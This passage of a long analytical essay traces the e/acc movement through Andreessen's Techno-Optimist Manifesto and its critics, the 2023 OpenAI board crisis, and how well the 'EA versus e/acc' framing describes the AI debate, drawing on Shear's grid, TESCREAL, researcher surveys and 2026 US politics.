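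Andreessen's answer did not mention thermodynamics, minds without bodies or even AI. It is close to the argument of *The Great Stagnation*, a 2011 book by the economist Tyler Cowen. In 2019 Cowen and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of Stripe, had called for a new study of progress, and their efforts fostered the progress studies movement. Jezos may only have been polite as a host, but he had accepted as e/acc a position with none of the distinctive claims of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. After that it was hard to say what a person had to believe to count as e/acc, beyond wanting more growth.

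Eight days later the founders, still anonymous, defended e/acc for more than two hours on the Moment of Zen podcast, in *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023). In another Space that month, Grimes warned them, "You are freaking people out," and said she thought frightened people at non-profits would press for regulation. Undeterred, Andreessen published a 7,000-word essay in June. Gordon (2023) reported it as an attack on "doomers" in *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen*.

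### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

On 16 October Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) on his firm's website. It has about 5,200 words in 15 sections, and many of its paragraphs are single sentences beginning "We believe".

Andreessen defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". It is meant to ensure that the inventor Ray Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns, the idea that technological advances build on one another and come ever faster, continues to hold. But if it holds only because people work to fulfill it, it is hardly a law. Swarthy's theses had a similar problem, since they described a force as unstoppable but also required everyone to push it.

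Andreessen credits Nick Land with the term "techno-capital machine". In his account, competition and trade lower prices, which leaves people with money to spend. Their spending creates demand for new goods, which more people and machines then produce. He insists that the machine "works for us", but in March he had summarised Land as believing that it has goals of its own and has enslaved mankind. So he knew he was leaving out this part of Land's view, but he gives no argument for doing so.

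Andreessen is blunter than the founders about slowing AI. He writes that any deceleration "will cost lives", and that deaths which a blocked AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". This repeats Verdon's argument about the harm done by delay and adds the accusation of murder. That accusation is hard to confine to decels, because the same standard would make a murderer of an investor who funds a photo-sharing app instead of medical AI, and of anyone who rushes out a system that kills people. Andreessen also never argues that advanced AI would be safe, which is the point in dispute.

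Andreessen says a "mass demoralization campaign" has attacked technology for sixty years under various names. He lists twelve, starting with "existential risk", a term Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002. The others include "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management". Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He lists stagnation, central planning, bureaucracy, monopolies, the "know-it-all credentialed expert", the precautionary principle, deceleration, and Nietzsche's Last Man, who wants only comfort.

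The manifesto ends with a list of 56 "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism", whose work Andreessen recommends in place of citations. @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord come first, followed by @PessimistsArc, because the list is alphabetical by first name, with Twitter handles at the top. The list also includes Land, Adam Smith, John Galt (a character in an Ayn Rand novel) and Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian Futurist and early Fascist whose own manifesto Andreessen paraphrases.

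The phrases "effective altruism", "effective accelerationism" and "e/acc" do not appear in the manifesto, so a reader who did not recognise the two handles could finish it without learning that e/acc existed. But Andreessen does compete with effective altruists on their original subject, poverty. He calls markets "by far the most effective way" to lift large numbers of people out of it, which recalls Masad's reading of "effective" in March. He also calls innovation "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio", citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. That estimate is an average over past inventions. It is not evidence that the value reaches the people who need it most, or of what one unusually dangerous invention might do.

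### What he took and what he added

Andreessen shares several ideas with the Notes besides the techno-capital machine. He treats markets as a form of intelligence and competition as a kind of evolution, thinks central planners know too little, wants to embrace "variance", and hopes life will spread to the stars.

The energy targets are similar too. Andreessen wants to raise everyone to the level of energy use "we have" and then multiply it by a thousand. If "we" are Americans, who each use about 9 kilowatts including industry and transport, eight billion people would then use about 7 × 10¹⁶ watts. That is roughly 40% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, which is close to a Type I civilisation on the Kardashev scale that Verdon uses. Andreessen expects nuclear power to supply the energy without harming the environment. But almost all energy ends up as heat, whatever its source, and this much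 would warm the planet by tens of degrees unless people used most of it away from Earth.

Andreessen never mentions entropy or the will of the universe, and he does not look forward to minds that replace ours. These omissions matter more than what he borrowed, because they made e/acc's conclusions available to people who would have found its premises absurd or frightening. E/acc's founders profess no allegiance to biology, but Andreessen wants 50 billion people or more, calls them "the ultimate resource", and writes that humans will always be the masters of technology. He bases his case on economists such as Friedrich Hayek and David Ricardo, while the founders base theirs on physics. He also adds his own call for a strong America, campaign for nuclear power and hostility to a universal basic income.

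### The critics and Andreessen's answer

Meyer (2023) responded the day after the manifesto appeared with *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. He was right on both counts. Andreessen says that techno-optimism is "not a political philosophy", but he takes sides on welfare, energy, regulation and national defence. He also says he is not a utopian, but he wants to push prices towards zero and drive intelligence and energy "to infinity".

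Jag Bhalla and Robinson (2023), in *'Techno-Optimism' is Not Something You Should Believe In*, accused Andreessen of blind faith in markets and technology, and of encouraging indifference to suffering. The second charge is too harsh, since much of the manifesto is about ending poverty. The charge of blind faith is more justified. Andreessen's opening example of technology solving a problem is the Green Revolution, which raised harvests in poor countries from the 1940s onwards. Because the Rockefeller and Ford foundations and several governments paid for much of that work, it supports the case for philanthropy better than the case for free markets.

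Kevin Munger (2023), in *Accelerationism is Terrorism*, began with the philosopher Ivan Illich's warning that an unlimited rate of change makes lawful community meaningless. The title is exaggerated, but Andreessen has no good answer to the complaint about speed, because a list of inventions that turned out well does not show that people could have absorbed them all at once. On a point that bears on AI, he concedes it is "undoubtedly true" that technology removes choice as machines make decisions for us, but replies that material abundance more than makes up for it. This concession is hard to reconcile with his claim that humans will always be the masters of technology.

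The New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, who also wants America to build more, objected to the tone. Fortune (2023) quotes him calling this kind of futurism "accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice". He argued that its contempt for so much of society would turn people against growth.

Andreessen and his partner answered listeners' questions about the essay in a podcast that same month, including how technology could help marginalised communities (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023). Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had interviewed Andreessen earlier in the year, published counterarguments to the essay. According to the encyclopedia entry *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen permanently blocked him on Twitter.

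### November and December 2023

On Monday 6 November, a few hours after OpenAI's developer conference, hundreds of people went to a San Francisco nightclub for a party called "Keep AI Open". Grimes played records, and a banner read "Accelerate or Die". Kevin Roose, in *The Automation Race*, calls it a coming-out party for a movement he had at first dismissed as a fringe novelty.

OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November. The next afternoon Andreessen posted "E/acc!", and Jezos advised readers to make sure their boards were "e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined". Altman returned on Tuesday 21 November, and most of the directors who had voted against him left.

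The press took up the label during those four days. On the Sunday, Lichtenberg (2023) wrote in *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* that nobody outside knew exactly why the board had acted, but he still presented the dispute as accelerationists against doomers. He explained e/acc to Fortune's readers as a play on effective altruism, which he said Bankman-Fried had "made infamous". By December, The Free Press was describing two camps, EA and e/acc, fighting over the soul of Silicon Valley. Émile Torres, a critic of both, noted in Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that this framing came from the media.

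On 1 December, Baker-White identified Jezos in Forbes as Guillaume Verdon. Verdon soon began giving interviews under his own name and announced $14.1 million in seed funding for his company, Extropic.

Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, spoke at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California the following day. Martin (2023) reported in *'We cannot let China get these chips'* that she mainly wanted more money to keep advanced chips out of China's hands. But she also mentioned a Silicon Valley attitude that she called "effective acceleration", getting the name slightly wrong, and linked it with the old motto "move fast and break things". "We can't embrace that with AI, it's too dangerous," she said. A few friends had made up the name effective accelerationism eighteen months earlier. Roose thought that e/acc's supporters took such warnings as proof that they had trolled the right people,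 but Grimes had told them to fear this kind of official attention.

Replying to Raimondo in The National Interest's *Commerce Secretary Antagonizes Chip Manufacturers Amid Conflicting AI Messaging*, the engineer Dylan Dean argued that if AI is very dangerous, America must stay ahead of China, and if it is not, there is no reason to slow down. That leaves out what seems to have been Raimondo's position, that a country can try to stay ahead and still test what it builds.

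By mid-December the label had reached Europe. Smith (2023), in *Can Marc Andreessen's e/acc techno-optimist vision work in fusty old Europe?*, called it the new "profile badge of honour" for founders who used to display pictures of bored apes. Smith also wrote that Andreessen had inspired the subculture, but Andreessen joined it ten months after it began. Much of e/acc admires Elon Musk, but he told its fans to be careful "with this stuff", according to Business Insider's *E/acc is Silicon Valley's response to all your negativity* (2024). According to the same article, from 5 January, Andreessen "at one time" had "e/acc" in his bio.

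## "EA versus e/acc" as a description of the AI debate

By the end of 2023, many journalists were describing the whole debate about AI as a contest between effective altruism and e/acc. That description places everyone on a single line from caution to speed, with effective altruists at one end and e/acc's supporters at the other. If it is accurate, how fast someone wants AI to advance should predict most of their other views about AI, including whether it could wipe out humanity, whether governments should regulate it, and whether companies should let anyone download their models.

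The prediction holds for the most committed people at each end. Torres, who dislikes both movements, reports in Truthdig that Verdon put the probability of an AI catastrophe at "zero or near zero", though Verdon declined to give Fridman a figure. The effective altruists who work on AI believe that safety research has fallen behind research on making AI more powerful, and they want governments to hold back the more powerful AI until safety research catches up. Torres calls them longtermists to distinguish them from the many effective altruists who care mainly about poverty or animals.

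A disagreement about how likely an AI catastrophe is can lead to disagreements about both regulation and open release, which is the best reason for dividing the debate into two sides. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is almost impossible will see regulation as a burden with no benefit, and will see little harm in publishing the strongest models. Someone who puts the risk at 10% will think a delay is justified, and will worry that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

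### Shear's grid

Emmett Shear ran OpenAI for about three days in November 2023, between Altman's removal and return. In *Emmett Shear on AI's culture wars*, an interview with Segan, he said that "EA and e/acc are mostly the same people", divided only by a value judgement about whether it would be bad for humanity to die out. Business Insider had quoted the remark by 30 December, according to Language Log.

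Shear sorts people by their answers to three questions. He asks whether current AI is on the way to general intelligence, whether an AI as clever as a human could go on to make itself far cleverer, and whether it would matter if the result got rid of us. Effective altruists who fear AI and the original e/acc both say yes to the first two and disagree only about the last. Techno-optimists like Andreessen, in Shear's view, want speed because they do not expect AI to be especially powerful. He crosses the size of AI's effects with the speed people want:

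| | Go fast | Slow down or regulate |
|---|---|---|
| AI will change everything | The original e/acc | Effective altruists who fear AI |
| AI is one more technology | Techno-optimists | Left-wing critics of big technology companies |

A single line from EA to e/acc shows only the columns of this grid. It groups e/acc with the techno-optimists, although Shear thinks their beliefs about AI differ greatly. It also groups critics of big technology companies with effective altruists, whose predictions those critics reject.

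Shear's grid is more convincing than his remark. If Verdon thinks a catastrophe is nearly impossible, he disagrees with effective altruists about the facts as well as about values. Shear also says that effective altruists accept the "orthogonality thesis", the claim that a very intelligent system could pursue almost any goal, including one terrible for us. Whether that claim is true doesn't depend on anyone's values. Shear's remark fits a literal reading of the founders' 2022 *Notes*, with their indifference to biology, better than it fits Verdon's later hope that people will augment themselves with AI. It is debatable whether Andreessen, who wants to drive intelligence "to infinity", thinks AI is just another technology.

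Shear is right about the shared background, though. He points out that Yudkowsky argued in 2001 for building a "machine god" as soon as possible, then changed his mind when he concluded that it would probably kill everyone. Shear says he has seen some e/acc supporters make the same shift.

He also thinks labels do harm. He calls them "rallying flags for tribes", and says that people decide they are e/acc and only then look for what their policy goals are. But labels are also useful. In 2023 a founder who was tired of hearing about AI risk could find allies by adding "e/acc" to a profile, without reading any of the movement's arguments about thermodynamics.

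### One family, or one cover story

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru put both movements in a larger family they call TESCREAL, short for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These are, roughly, beliefs in enhancing humans, settling space and creating superhuman minds, and some of the communities where such beliefs are common. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, she and Torres trace the ambition to build AGI back to twentieth-century eugenics.

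Torres considers e/acc a variant of the same bundle and calls its quarrel with effective altruism a "family dispute". On an imaginary map of ideologies five feet across, Torres would place the two about an inch apart, and the study of AI's present harms three feet from both. The evidence that the two are close is quite good. MacAskill has written that if future people are sufficiently well off, a civilisation twice as large is twice as good, and like Verdon, he fears technological stagnation. Bostrom thinks that never changing human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. E/acc's founders are therefore wrong to suppose that indifference to biology sets them apart.

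Ozy Brennan replied to Gebru and Torres in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with close ties to effective altruism. Brennan agrees that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that would surprise most people, such as that human minds are not special and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares this to a medieval peasant noticing that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all, when an effective altruist can easily fear AI without wanting to become posthuman.

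Brennan's distinction matters for AI policy because people who share a picture of the far future can still disagree completely about what a government should do next year. Torres's map places people who want to ban the most advanced AI very close to people who want no new rules for it at all.

Molly White's Citation Needed essay focuses more on who benefits from EA and e/acc than on their ideas. She argues that followers of both can justify nearly anything they want to do, and that what they want is often to get rich. Both movements also assume that AGI is close, which she thinks distracts people from biased algorithms, badly treated workers and the rights of artists. She concludes that there are "far more than two sides" to the story.

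White's suspicion is reasonable when it concerns investors who oppose rules that would cost them money. It is less reasonable when it concerns people who ask for a pause, which would cost AI companies a great deal. The suspicion may still be partly right, because talk of extinction can make a company's product sound powerful, attract staff and investors, and help large companies shape the rules. But a company's reasons for repeating a claim do not show whether the claim is true.

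### How opinions vary

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) list those commercial advantages in *Views on AI aren't binary*, where they argue more broadly against sorting people into two camps. The camps are "AI ethics", whose members study harms that AI already causes, and "AI safety", whose members worry about losing control of it. The researchers reviewed papers, open letters and social media posts, and did not conduct a survey. In the published abstract, they say the general lessons also apply to related tensions.

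They name nine questions on which people disagree:

- whether AI will soon do most economically useful work
- whether anyone can measure intelligence as a quantity
- whether recent generative AI is a real leap in ability
- whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic
- how far people can steer technology at all
- whether there is a global race to build the best AI, and what follows if there is
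- whether companies gain from talk of extinction
- how much control individuals should have over AI systems
- whether openly released models will become a serious danger

Answers to these questions may be correlated, but an answer to one does not determine the others. A person can think that AI companies have too much power and also that open models are dangerous, in which case the usual remedy for the first problem makes the second worse. Bristow and colleagues count e/acc as one of many identities, alongside d/acc, regulators and open-source developers. Because they collected questions instead of answers, they cannot say how many people hold each combination of views.

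Surveys give a rough idea of how opinion on AI divides. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey by Bao and colleagues that compared 2,352 AI scientists with the public. Bao's team used latent profile analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of answers, and found five groups. Among the scientists, 41% were "ambivalent", seeing both high risks and high benefits, 29% were "ambiguous", 21% were positive, 9.5% were sceptical and almost none were indifferent. Among the public, 46% were ambiguous, 25% sceptical, 21% ambivalent and only 4% positive.

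The ambivalent scientists do not fit well on a single line from fear to hope, because its middle represents people who see moderate risks and benefits, and these scientists see a lot of both. However, the survey covered risks and benefits in general, so it does not show how fast these scientists want AI to advance. Their views on speed might still fit on a single line.

O'Donovan's team surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Only 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. The team concludes that most researchers see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a future superintelligence.

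The 3% is easy to overinterpret, because someone can think AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry most about a harm that is happening now. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, 5% was the median estimate of the probability of extinction or a similar disaster, though O'Donovan's team considers that question misleading. Fewer than 8% of the people the team invited to its own survey started it, and AI has advanced a long way since respondents answered.

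Some opinions do cluster as "EA versus e/acc" suggests. Tech Brew (2025) reported on a survey in which AI researchers who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. But effective altruists who fear AI are the exception, because they usually expect AGI too. Experts are also more optimistic than the public. In Pew Research Center polling described by Communications of the ACM, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over twenty years, compared with 17% of the public.

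### Cases that do not fit

The OpenAI crisis is a poor example of a conflict between two camps, although it did more than anything else to popularise that idea. In its announcement, the board accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with it and did not mention the speed of AI development. Shear said during the crisis that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, a law firm's review found that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion. Two months later Helen Toner, one of the directors, gave a fuller account, saying that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had misinformed it about the company's safety processes.

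Safety was one of the subjects on which the directors felt they could not trust Altman, but a director with no view about extinction could have voted to remove him for the same reasons. The people involved also do not fit the EA and e/acc camps. Altman had asked governments to regulate AI, as Truthdig points out. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, voted to remove him and three days later signed a letter demanding his return. Shear, who thinks there is a substantial chance that AI will kill us all if we build it wrongly, helped to negotiate that return.

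Anthropic is an even harder case. It has warned about catastrophic risks from AI since it began, yet it builds some of the world's most powerful AI. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) cites Time's finding that Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep EA ties, though neither its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nor its president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist. An EA-linked funder also reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The usual defence is that if someone is going to build dangerous AI, it should be someone careful. People who accept this argument favour both caution and speed, and effective altruists disagree bitterly about it.

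Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, tried to avoid choosing between the two sides. In his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he proposed d/acc, whose "d" stands for "defensive" and "decentralised", among other things. He wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, and to be unusually careful with AI. He told e/acc readers that d/acc was a more selective version of their own view, and told effective altruists that it was a new name for one of their old ideas. Both descriptions are fair. His position doesn't fit at a single point on a scale from slow to fast, because the speed he favours depends on the technology.

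Researchers who study AI's present harms fit worst on a line between EA and e/acc. Many of them want strict regulation, which would place them beside effective altruists. But when the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in March 2023, a number of them attacked its letter for dwelling on speculative dangers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who made the case for AI as a normal technology in 2025, are also hard to place. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. So they agree with e/acc that fears of superintelligence do not justify drastic restrictions, but they doubt the rapid transformation that e/acc looks forward to.

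### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

In 2024 Bristow and colleagues feared that party politics would take over arguments about AI, but thought it had not entirely done so yet. By September 2026 it largely had, at least in the United States. After Altman and Amodei loudly warned about AI, President Trump conceded that it needed some regulation but blamed the alarm on unidentified "negative forces", according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he wrote on his social network the next day, 14 September, "I am the Hoax Buster". By the hoax he meant the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world.

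*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) quotes other posts from that day, in which Trump described a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Trump also asked why chief executives would seek rules that could cripple their own companies. White suspects that talk of AGI serves the industry, but Trump could not see how it did.

None of these remarks names effective altruism, but Trump's officials did. In the same week, @DoWCTO, a Pentagon account, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", as Scribner and Forlini (2026) confirm in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has accused effective altruism of "sanctimonious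 rhetoric", and Trump's adviser David Sacks speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

The officials' complaint looks like e/acc's, but none of these remarks mentions e/acc, and the Pentagon's slogan sets effective altruism against "Americanism". Basu calls Trump "an AI accelerationist from the start", but that is a reporter's description. The administration's stated reason for speed is the race with China, and Forlini adds the fear that a slowdown would hurt the stock market. A government could have both motives without knowing about e/acc. Verdon says he is aligned with the administration, which shows that he approves of it but is not evidence that he influenced it.

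The e/acc label has faded and become more general. Shear thought by late 2023 that famous investors had turned it into another word for liking technology, and joked, "Like I'm an e/acc now." Verdon was still giving interviews about e/acc in July 2026, but it is hard to know how many people keep the tag in their profiles. Effective altruism, meanwhile, has become better known as a villain than e/acc ever was as its rival. The attacks on effective altruism have not obviously worked. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

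The two sides were also willing to meet. On 24 September, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that the president's allies were presenting Amodei as the face of "doomerism". Three days later, Trump was planning to have dinner with him, according to ABC News' *Trump said he would dine with Anthropic CEO amid mounting AI debate* (2026).
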